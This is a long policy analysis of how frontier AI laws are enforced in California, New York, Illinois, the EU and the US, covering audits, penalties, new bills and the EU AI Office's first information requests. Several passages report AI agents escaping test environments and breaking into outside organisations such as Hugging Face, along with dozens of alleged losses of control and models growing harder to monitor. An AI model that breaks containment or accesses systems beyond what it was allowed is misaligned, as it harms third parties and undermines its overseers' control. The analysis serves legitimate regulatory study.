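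AB 1405 has a good remedy for several of these problems. The auditor must describe anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. But this report goes only to the audited company, which need not publish it. Illinois requires publication but no separate section on limitations. Combining the two rules would burden developers very little.

### Security and trade secrets

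Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. An outsider might steal a model's weights, and a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. An auditor who works for several developers might also pass one company's methods to another.

Outside testers can cause accidents too. eWeek reports that during a test by the security firm Irregular, a configuration error let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service. ITPro links the same firm's errors to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. These incidents and the UK institute's experience in July are a fairly strong argument for checking evaluators' security before giving them a model without safeguards.

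OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California laws. OpenAI would still prefer a federal requirement, with consistent standards for "assessor qualifications, security, and access to highly sensitive information" (MLex (2026)). BSA, a software industry group, argues that California is building an auditing system before the standards for it exist. BSA is right that the standards are immature, but auditors are unlikely to develop good ones without audits to conduct, and Illinois has given them until 2028 to do so.

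Legislators have answered the security concerns mainly by controlling how auditors handle information. In Illinois, a developer may require the auditor to review documents on the developer's premises, keep them confidential, and not take notes or copy or remove anything. The developer may also redact the published report, on much the same terms as in California. Evaluators usually do not need a copy of the model's weights, because they can run their tests on the developer's computers.

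The limits on notes and copies could damage the audit itself. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their supporting documentation for at least ten years, which lets investigators check the work later. If a developer wanted to use one audit in both states but barred the auditor from keeping any material, the auditor might be unable to comply with California's rule. An archive at the developer's office that only the auditor and state investigators could open would protect the secrets and preserve the evidence.

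## Enforcing the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

An audit finding or an employee's warning has little effect on a developer unless an official can act on it. Under all three state laws, that official is usually the attorney general, and a separate agency runs the system.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
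| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Who can act against a violation | Only the attorney general | The new office and, for some duties, the attorney general | Only the attorney general |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature had sent her allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

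Legislators also cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the changes they made to answer the bill's opponents.

### What California has to prove

The California Legislature lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not meet the law's requirements;
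- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The attorney general must prove harm only where the definition of an incident includes it. The penalty section does not mention intent and the good-faith defense covers only statements, so a company that forgets to send a summary breaks the law just as one that withholds it does.

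The size of a penalty under SB 53 depends on "the severity of the violation", but the statute does not define how to measure severity. A judge might consider how dangerous the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company hid it. California's general unfair competition law directs judges to weigh factors such as persistence, willfulness and the defendant's wealth. SB 53 has no such list, and a developer could argue that its wealth is irrelevant to the severity of a violation.

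SB 53 also gives the attorney general no power to seek an injunction. If the attorney general learns that a company is about to release a model without a test the company promised in its framework, SB 53 only lets the state sue for money after the release. To stop the release, the state would have to use another law, which SB 53 allows it to do.

The only people who can sue under SB 53 itself are covered employees who suffer retaliation or whose contracts stop them from reporting dangers. They can get an injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company violated their rights, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. The injunction might protect an employee's job, but it would not keep a model off the market. A hospital attacked by an AI agent could not sue under SB 53, though it could still sue under general law.

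New York's office has an advantage here because it can write rules. If developers disagree about what an incident report must contain, the office can settle the question in advance for all of them. California's Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only on whether to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's. The state's attorney general has to resolve everything else one lawsuit at a time.

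### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more on average than it gains:

chance of being penalized × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside test that would delay a launch by a month, at a cost of $500 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, skipping the test and paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would leave it $499 million better off. If the chance of being caught is only one in five, the expected penalty falls to $200,000, and the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the breach.

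The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. The largest developers have far more revenue than that. For a company with $50 billion a year, the maximum penalty is 0.002% of annual revenue.

The penalty is still large enough to make companies produce routine documents. Suppose writing a risk summary and sending it to the state costs $200,000 in staff time. If failing to do so carried an even chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $500,000, so complying would be cheaper. But the penalty is much too small to make a company delay a valuable product or reveal a finding that would force a delay.

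Companies also risk more than the fine. If a court found that a developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk, customers might leave and investors might sue. If these losses came to $1 billion, a 60% chance of such a judgment would outweigh the $500 million gain even without the fine. A company about to sell shares to the public has particular reason to worry. But the losses could be smaller, because customers and investors may not care much about a missed test if the model works well.

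SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. According to FPF, they could have reached 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Both are less than a $500 million gain from a single breach, but much closer to it than $1 million is.

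### Counting violations

SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but does not define "violation", so the total penalty can vary greatly depending on how a court counts violations.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that every new model will get three outside tests, then releases two models without any. The company would argue that it failed to comply with its framework once, so the maximum penalty is $1 million. The attorney general would argue that the company skipped six tests, so the maximum is $6 million. If each skipped test counted as a new violation every day the models stayed on the market, the maximum after 30 days would be $180 million.

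The attorney general's count of six seems the most natural, because each test is a separate promise the company could have kept or broken. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. Daily counting is harder to justify because the statute does not mention days, and legislators who want daily penalties usually say so.

Counting violations is a different problem for false statements, because one statement can reach millions of people. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation of the false advertising law for each person misled. But the maximum penalty under that law was $2,500 per violation. At $1 million per reader, a misleading system card with one million readers could produce a $1 trillion penalty, so a court would almost certainly count each statement once.

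One event can also break several rules. A company that concealed a critical safety incident might commit three violations by failing to report it, ignoring the incident procedure in its framework and publishing a false statement that nothing had happened.

OpenAI allegedly did not disclose more than 50 losses of control. If SB 53 had required it to report each one to the state, and it had reported none, the maximum penalty would exceed $50 million, counting each failure to report as a separate violation. However, few if any of these incidents are likely to meet the statute's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so any fine for not reporting them would probably be much smaller.

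How violations are counted matters even more in New York, because the maximum penalty is higher for later violations. If a New York court treated a breach as a new violation on each of 30 days, the total could reach $88 million, compared with $30 million in California. Both totals are still well below $500 million.

### No penalties so far

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so nobody can have sued under them. In California, nobody appears to have sued for penalties under SB 53 as of early December 2026. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes the attorney general's office as "continuing to monitor" compliance with SB 53, and treats this as separate from the office's lawsuit against OpenAI over the security of its testing.

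It is too early to read much into the lack of cases. The law is less than a year old, investigations take time, and a company that receives a private warning may fix the problem without a lawsuit. But until there is a case, companies can only guess at the first factor in the deterrence calculation. A first judgment would be useful even if the penalty were small, because it would show how courts count violations and measure severity. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk assessments in OpenAI's reports would be a good first case because the evidence is mostly public.

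### The governor's report

California began to reconsider SB 53 after the summer's incidents. In September 2026 Newsom ordered a group of experts to study new safety rules, including a way to shut down dangerous models. The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's summary of its main proposals, the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

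The report also calls for the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If each model can build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone outside the company to follow, and perhaps for people inside it too.

Some of these ideas, including baseline standards and the shutdown, were in SB 1047. Newsom has said that vetoing the bill was "the right decision at the time". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told CalMatters that Newsom's change of mind was "a 'Welcome to the team' situation".

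Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to carry out the proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has said he will issue an executive order so that agencies can start preparing before the bills pass.

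### AB 1: evaluators and emergency orders

On December 7, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors. His office would have to enforce the bill, so his support is some evidence that the office finds the current law too weak.

| | SB 53 today | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
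| Company size for the heaviest duties | $500 million in annual revenue | $100 million in annual spending on frontier AI research and development |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Risk assessment | The company follows its framework | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | The company describes any that it uses | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |
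| Emergency powers | None | Orders to contain an incident or disclose information |

*The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's web page on her bill, says the bill would expand incident reporting to cover the summer's losses of control. For such cases, this change matters more than lowering the casualty threshold from 50 people to one. Nobody died or was seriously injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the lower threshold alone would not have made that attack reportable.

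The lower threshold would mainly affect frameworks and risk assessments. A company can now set aside a danger that might kill ten people, because it is not catastrophic under SB 53, but could not do so under AB 1. However, even everyday products such as ladders pose a risk of one death, and a company that had to assess every such risk might pay less attention to the worst ones. The bill should require companies to rank risks by severity, so that they analyze a possible pandemic in more depth than a faulty medical answer.

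*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a supporter's commentary on both bills, adds that AB 1 would lower California's compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The lower threshold would cover many of the models that the current one misses.

State-assigned evaluators working inside large developers would address two weaknesses of the Illinois audits, because the company would not choose the evaluator and the evaluator would be present as events happened. An evaluator who sees a test result on the day it arrives can also raise the chance of discovering a breach. In the deterrence calculation, raising that chance from 5% to 50% has the same effect as making the fine ten times larger.

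An emergency order could cost a company more than any fine in SB 53. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. A company might skip a test to avoid a month's delay. If its model then caused an emergency and the state suspended the model for a month, the company would lose the $500 million it had tried to save, and probably more, because customers dislike losing a product they already depend on.

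But such an order requires an emergency, so it can't be used to punish every breach. A company might skip a test without causing an emergency. An order would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. The state could tell the developer to stop running it, but thousands of copies would remain on other people's computers. FPF notes that critics called SB 1047's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The infeasibility objection is weak when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, but strong once copies have spread.

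The state could also issue an order over a false alarm and cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. That risk may make officials hesitate to use the power. A short time limit on each order and a fast hearing before a judge would reduce both problems.

### SB 27: slowing development

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. It would regulate how fast companies can improve their models, whereas SB 53 mostly regulates how they manage risk.

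Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and advised one of its sponsors, but their post is also the most useful criticism of it so far. The bill's main limits would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

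From April 1, 2027, such a company could use only a certain share of its computing power for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. After last changing a model's weights, it would also have to wait a set period before using that model to automate its research. During the wait, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

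From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. The companies would also publish regular reports on their models' abilities and how they divide their computing power.

The penalties are far heavier than SB 53's. The attorney general could seek an injunction and a fine for each violation on each day, up to $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill does not yet specify the percentage, but at 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue would face up to $50 million a day. Thirty days of violation at the maximum fine would cost $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed a $500 million gain if the chance of being penalized were more than one in three.

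Proving a violation could take much longer, however. An attorney general seeking the $1.5 billion penalty would need evidence that the company had exceeded the limit. Independent verification of the companies' computing reports would not begin until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the limit starts, and the regulator could not audit the figures itself in the meantime. Each company could also choose how to measure its computing power. One close to the limit might choose a method, and assign work to its various kinds of chip, to make its research share look as small as possible.

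Lifland and colleagues worry most about small models, because the waiting period applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose the wait is six months, and a company trains a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations that does research better than its six-month-old large model. The company could use the new model immediately, so the wait would barely slow it down. They recommend removing or revising this exemption. Another gap is that a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer.

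The dates are ambitious. An ordinary California statute takes effect on January 1 of the following year, so SB 27 would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take effect in April. Legislators can begin advancing the bills when they return in January, but they may have to accept a later date.

A proposed federal law could also displace parts of either bill if Congress passes it first.

### Whether transparency is enough

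The case for a transparency law is that legislators know little about frontier AI, and what they do know quickly goes out of date. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in a report that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe what they call an evidence dilemma in their Carnegie report. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. They argue that making companies disclose what they know lets governments act now while collecting evidence for better rules later. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and think more should follow.

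The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that sponsors both new bills, thinks the first step has already proved inadequate. Its policy director, Andrew Doris, told CalMatters that the law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Bauer-Kahan's office complains that the public knows about most of the recent losses of control only because the companies chose to disclose them.

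That complaint is the most damaging because it is about whether SB 53 achieves its own purpose. The law was designed to produce evidence, but it did not clearly require a report on the year's best-known incident, and California then had to investigate to learn how many others there were. If the argument for transparency is that the state should learn before it regulates, the state has to receive the information. Carnegie and the Secure AI Project largely agree on this point.

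Some of SB 53's weaknesses came from bargaining, not from a theory of how to regulate a new technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators dropped mandatory independent audits, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The case for flexible rules doesn't require any of these changes. For example, a state can let a company design its own safety tests and still require an outsider to check the results.

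The main disagreement is over limits on what companies may do. Bailey's worry that rules quickly become outdated is strongest against SB 27, because a fixed cap on research computing might be too loose in a year if algorithms improve, or might hold back useful work for little benefit. The worry is weaker against AB 1's emergency orders, which let officials respond to the models that exist at the time.

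Supporters of SB 27 answer that waiting is riskier. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. If he is right, a state that spends two more years gathering evidence could finish after the most important decisions have been made. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because there may be so little time.

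How convincing this is depends a great deal on Woodside's forecast of when recursive self-improvement will arrive. But faster reporting, state-assigned evaluators and a larger fine would be worth having even if it were decades away, so legislators who doubt the forecast could pass those parts of AB 1 first and argue about SB 27's percentages separately.

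## Enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can question a company, test its model, demand changes and impose a fine on its own authority. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to win a lawsuit before a developer pays anything. A company that objects to a Commission decision must ask the EU courts to overturn it.

The AI Act leaves most rules on AI systems to national authorities but gives those on general-purpose models to the Commission alone (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). This has spared the model rules a delay among member states, only eight of which had reportedly notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over models when they need help with their own work.

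Since the summer of 2026, the AI Office has also supervised AI features inside very large platforms and search engines, and systems such as chatbots that developers build on their own models (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A complaint about ChatGPT as a product may therefore follow a different procedure from one about the model behind it. For systems, the Commission can impose penalties that grow until the company complies. Under its draft rules, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Various investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

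### From a complaint to the courts

A case about a model can begin with a complaint from the public, a whistleblower's message, a developer's own incident report or something the AI Office itself notices. A company that builds products on another developer's model can also complain, but it has to give reasons and describe the facts.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. None of these triggers obliges the Commission to act. At this stage, the developer has no formal right to reply and may not know that anyone has complained.

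| Step | What the Commission can do | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance | Answer, identify trade secrets, or dispute that the information is necessary |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do it | Explain its own tests and safeguards, and propose a secure form of access |
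| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, new safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | Comment beforehand, or offer commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | Penalize an intentional or negligent breach | Examine the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing |
| Court review | Defend its decision | Ask the EU's General Court to annul it |

When the Commission requests information, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong. In competition cases, the EU courts let the Commission demand facts but not an admission of wrongdoing, and an AI developer could probably rely on the same principle. If so, the Commission could ask how often agents had escaped from a test environment, but could not make the developer admit that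 it had broken the Act.

A developer that refuses to answer a request from the Commission can be fined even if it has done nothing else wrong, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In practice, the Commission may ask again first. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a process in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

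The AI Office may test a model to check whether its developer is complying, but only if the information it already has is insufficient. If it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model without asking for documents first. In either case it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

What an evaluator can learn about a model depends on the form of access. An evaluator using an ordinary programming interface can send the model requests and read its answers. With the weights, an evaluator could also remove the model's safeguards and find out what someone who stole it could do with it. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules on evaluations allowed the Commission to require access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules, an implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, cover evaluations and the proceedings that may lead to fines.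 They took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The draft required the Commission to check an outside expert's information security before appointing them (PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*), which is sensible because outside testers have already caused accidents. But if a developer refuses access, the Commission can only punish the refusal. It has no practical way to take a copy of a model from a server in the United States.

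An evaluation also matters because of a gap in Article 93. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as documentation, but the provision that allows this does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can request new safeguards against such a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern".

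The Act does not attach that condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall. A cautious official would still want test results before removing a product from 27 countries, because the Commission might have to justify the decision in court. These measures are all formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The developer normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission requests a measure, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and accept as a reason to close the matter. For example, a developer whose agents had attacked outside companies might promise to keep them off the internet until it had fixed its containment. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests a restriction of this kind in *Europe Says Its AI Rules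 Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

After a final decision, the developer has about two months to bring a case before the General Court. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing does not suspend the decision, so a company told to withdraw a model must do so unless a judge grants a temporary suspension. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Litigation can take many years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the company finally defeated that fine in 2024.

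### The maximum fine

The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million |

The €15 million maximum applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million. For the company in the first row, it is 15% of a year's turnover, five times the maximum percentage for the company in the last row. A laboratory with no sales can also face a substantial fine, unlike in California. Basing the percentage on the previous year's turnover benefits the fastest-growing companies. If a developer's turnover triples in a year, the maximum fine is only 1% of its current turnover.

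Suppose the developer with €30 billion in turnover could gain €500 million by skipping a safety test. At the maximum EU fine, the breach would lose money on average if the chance of being fined were above about 56% (500 ÷ 900). California's maximum penalty would be too small to deter it even if it were certain. But the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a breach and keep the fine proportionate. A fine of €90 million, a tenth of the maximum, would not deter this breach either.

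The Act does not specify whether a subsidiary's turnover includes its parent's. EU competition law counts the whole group's turnover where the parent controls the subsidiary. If the Commission used the same approach, a developer could not reduce a fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The signatories in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

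A signatory can point to the Code to show how it meets the Act's requirements. Meta has to show that it meets them in some other adequate way, as does xAI on transparency and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have done one or the other. The Commission warns in its 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

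A company that signs the Code can still be fined under the Act, but breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and the developer reports it after eight days. The Code sets a five-day deadline, while the Act requires only that the report be made "without undue delay". To fine a signatory, the Commission would still have to show that eight days was an undue delay, though this would be easier because the company had accepted the five-day deadline. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Commission would have to base a case against it on the Act alone.

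An honest developer, then, probably benefits from signing the Code. It gives up some room to argue but gets clearer instructions and perhaps fewer questions. A company that expects to miss the deadlines has more to gain by not signing.

Pandit thinks the Code could also help regulators prevent further incidents. Soares reports that signatories have promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office can therefore ask OpenAI for the risk assessment it made after the Hugging Face break-in and compare it with the earlier one.

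### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. She told Euractiv that not every developer had received the questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

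The Commission wanted to know about:

- **Security:** how developers protect models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model.
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access external testers get and what the developer does with their recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how the developer watches what people do with a model after its release.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen later said the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

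Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of them had ignored earlier informal questions. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published very little or nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about their own incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it considered insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the formal requests on October 9.

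The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking for the number of incidents is sensible because in California OpenAI allegedly would not give investigators details of its full set of incidents. An incomplete answer to the Commission could itself lead to a fine.

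On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, but the planned proceedings Bloomberg described do not include Google.

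Opening proceedings would matter mainly because they can end in a fine. PPC Land reports that, under the draft rules, the Commission could use its investigative powers without first opening proceedings.

OpenAI would have a good defense based on dates. Developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not apply when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case over a breach that continued after August 2, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected, or over a misleading answer in October.

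A Commission spokesperson, asked in September about Anthropic's call to slow AI development, said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission prefers to talk to companies first. Mätzler describes its approach before August as "very cooperative".

Cooperation can give a small office information faster than a legal fight. But when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific failures, the companies did not voluntarily disclose enough, and the Office had to use its formal powers. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, has called information requests "a necessary first step" that cannot enforce the Act alone. That seems right, although four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will go no further.

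### What limits the AI Office

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. They have to keep up with several companies that release new models every few months. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, so a shortage of evaluators also limits what it can demand. Outside experts can help, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that the office still needs more resources, expertise and political support.

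In an open letter to EU leaders, three policy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They therefore ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, Uuk reports. They also urge the Commission to use the rest of its powers if the information requests are not enough.

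Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute. This extension covers OpenAI's GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. The extension is becoming less important as companies retire their older models.

#### Models that only the developer uses

The dispute over unreleased models is more serious. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run to its retirement. On that view, a developer has to control an unreleased model as carefully as one it sells.

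Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. The Act exempts testing before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation and attacks a real company does not fit that definition well, because nobody planned to test it outside the simulation.

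The Commission has two possible arguments against this. If a developer eventually releases the model, the Commission can argue that the duty to manage its risks also covered the stages before release. If the developer never releases it, the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest that the model can still count as being on the market. They exclude purely internal uses only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot is arguably essential to the chatbot. The second argument is more ambitious, and no court has ruled on either. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, while lawyers consulted in October doubted that the Act reaches that far.

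If the argument succeeded, the power to withdraw models from the EU market would still do little about a model that was never on that market. Pandit notes that even for a released model, a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. For dangers inside a laboratory, the Commission would have to rely on fines, information requests and mitigation measures.

#### Trade pressure

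The developers most likely to face large fines are American, and the US government has treated European technology rules as a trade issue. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Export limits are a particular problem for the EU because its own AI companies need those chips. Withdrawing a leading model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, and they would complain to their governments.

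Trump's position has since weakened. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its efforts to reach a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. An agreement would make it harder to portray a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic as an attack on American business. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that discussions with Congress will take time, and the Commission may have to decide on proceedings against both companies within weeks.

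## Using US federal powers where no frontier statute exists

Congress has passed no law specifically for frontier models, so no US agency has powers like the AI Office's. Federal officials who want to hold a developer to account have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as protecting investors or keeping saboteurs out of military systems.

| Power | When it applies | Strongest tool | Use against a frontier developer |
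|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | When the president chooses, within existing law | Instructions to federal agencies | Early access to models, by request |
| Procurement law | A company sells to the government or its contractors | Excluding the supplier | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, and the courts split |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | A business deceives its customers | An order, with penalties for breaking it | Investigations, but apparently no case about catastrophic risk |
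| Defense Production Act | The national defense requires it | Compelling reports or priority supply | Compulsory reports in 2024, and a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
| Securities law | A company misleads investors | Penalties and damages | Apparently no judgment about AI safety claims |

Export controls, the other major federal power, restrict who may receive a chip or a model.

### Executive orders and the White House accord

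An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create duties for a private company unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, the main order on frontier models, created the voluntary 30-day early access period. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), this period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

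In practice, the government has obtained more than early access. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but a developer that refuses risks the kind of export controls the government imposed on Anthropic in June. There are no public criteria for these requests, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government was right to delay the broad launch or to end the delay.

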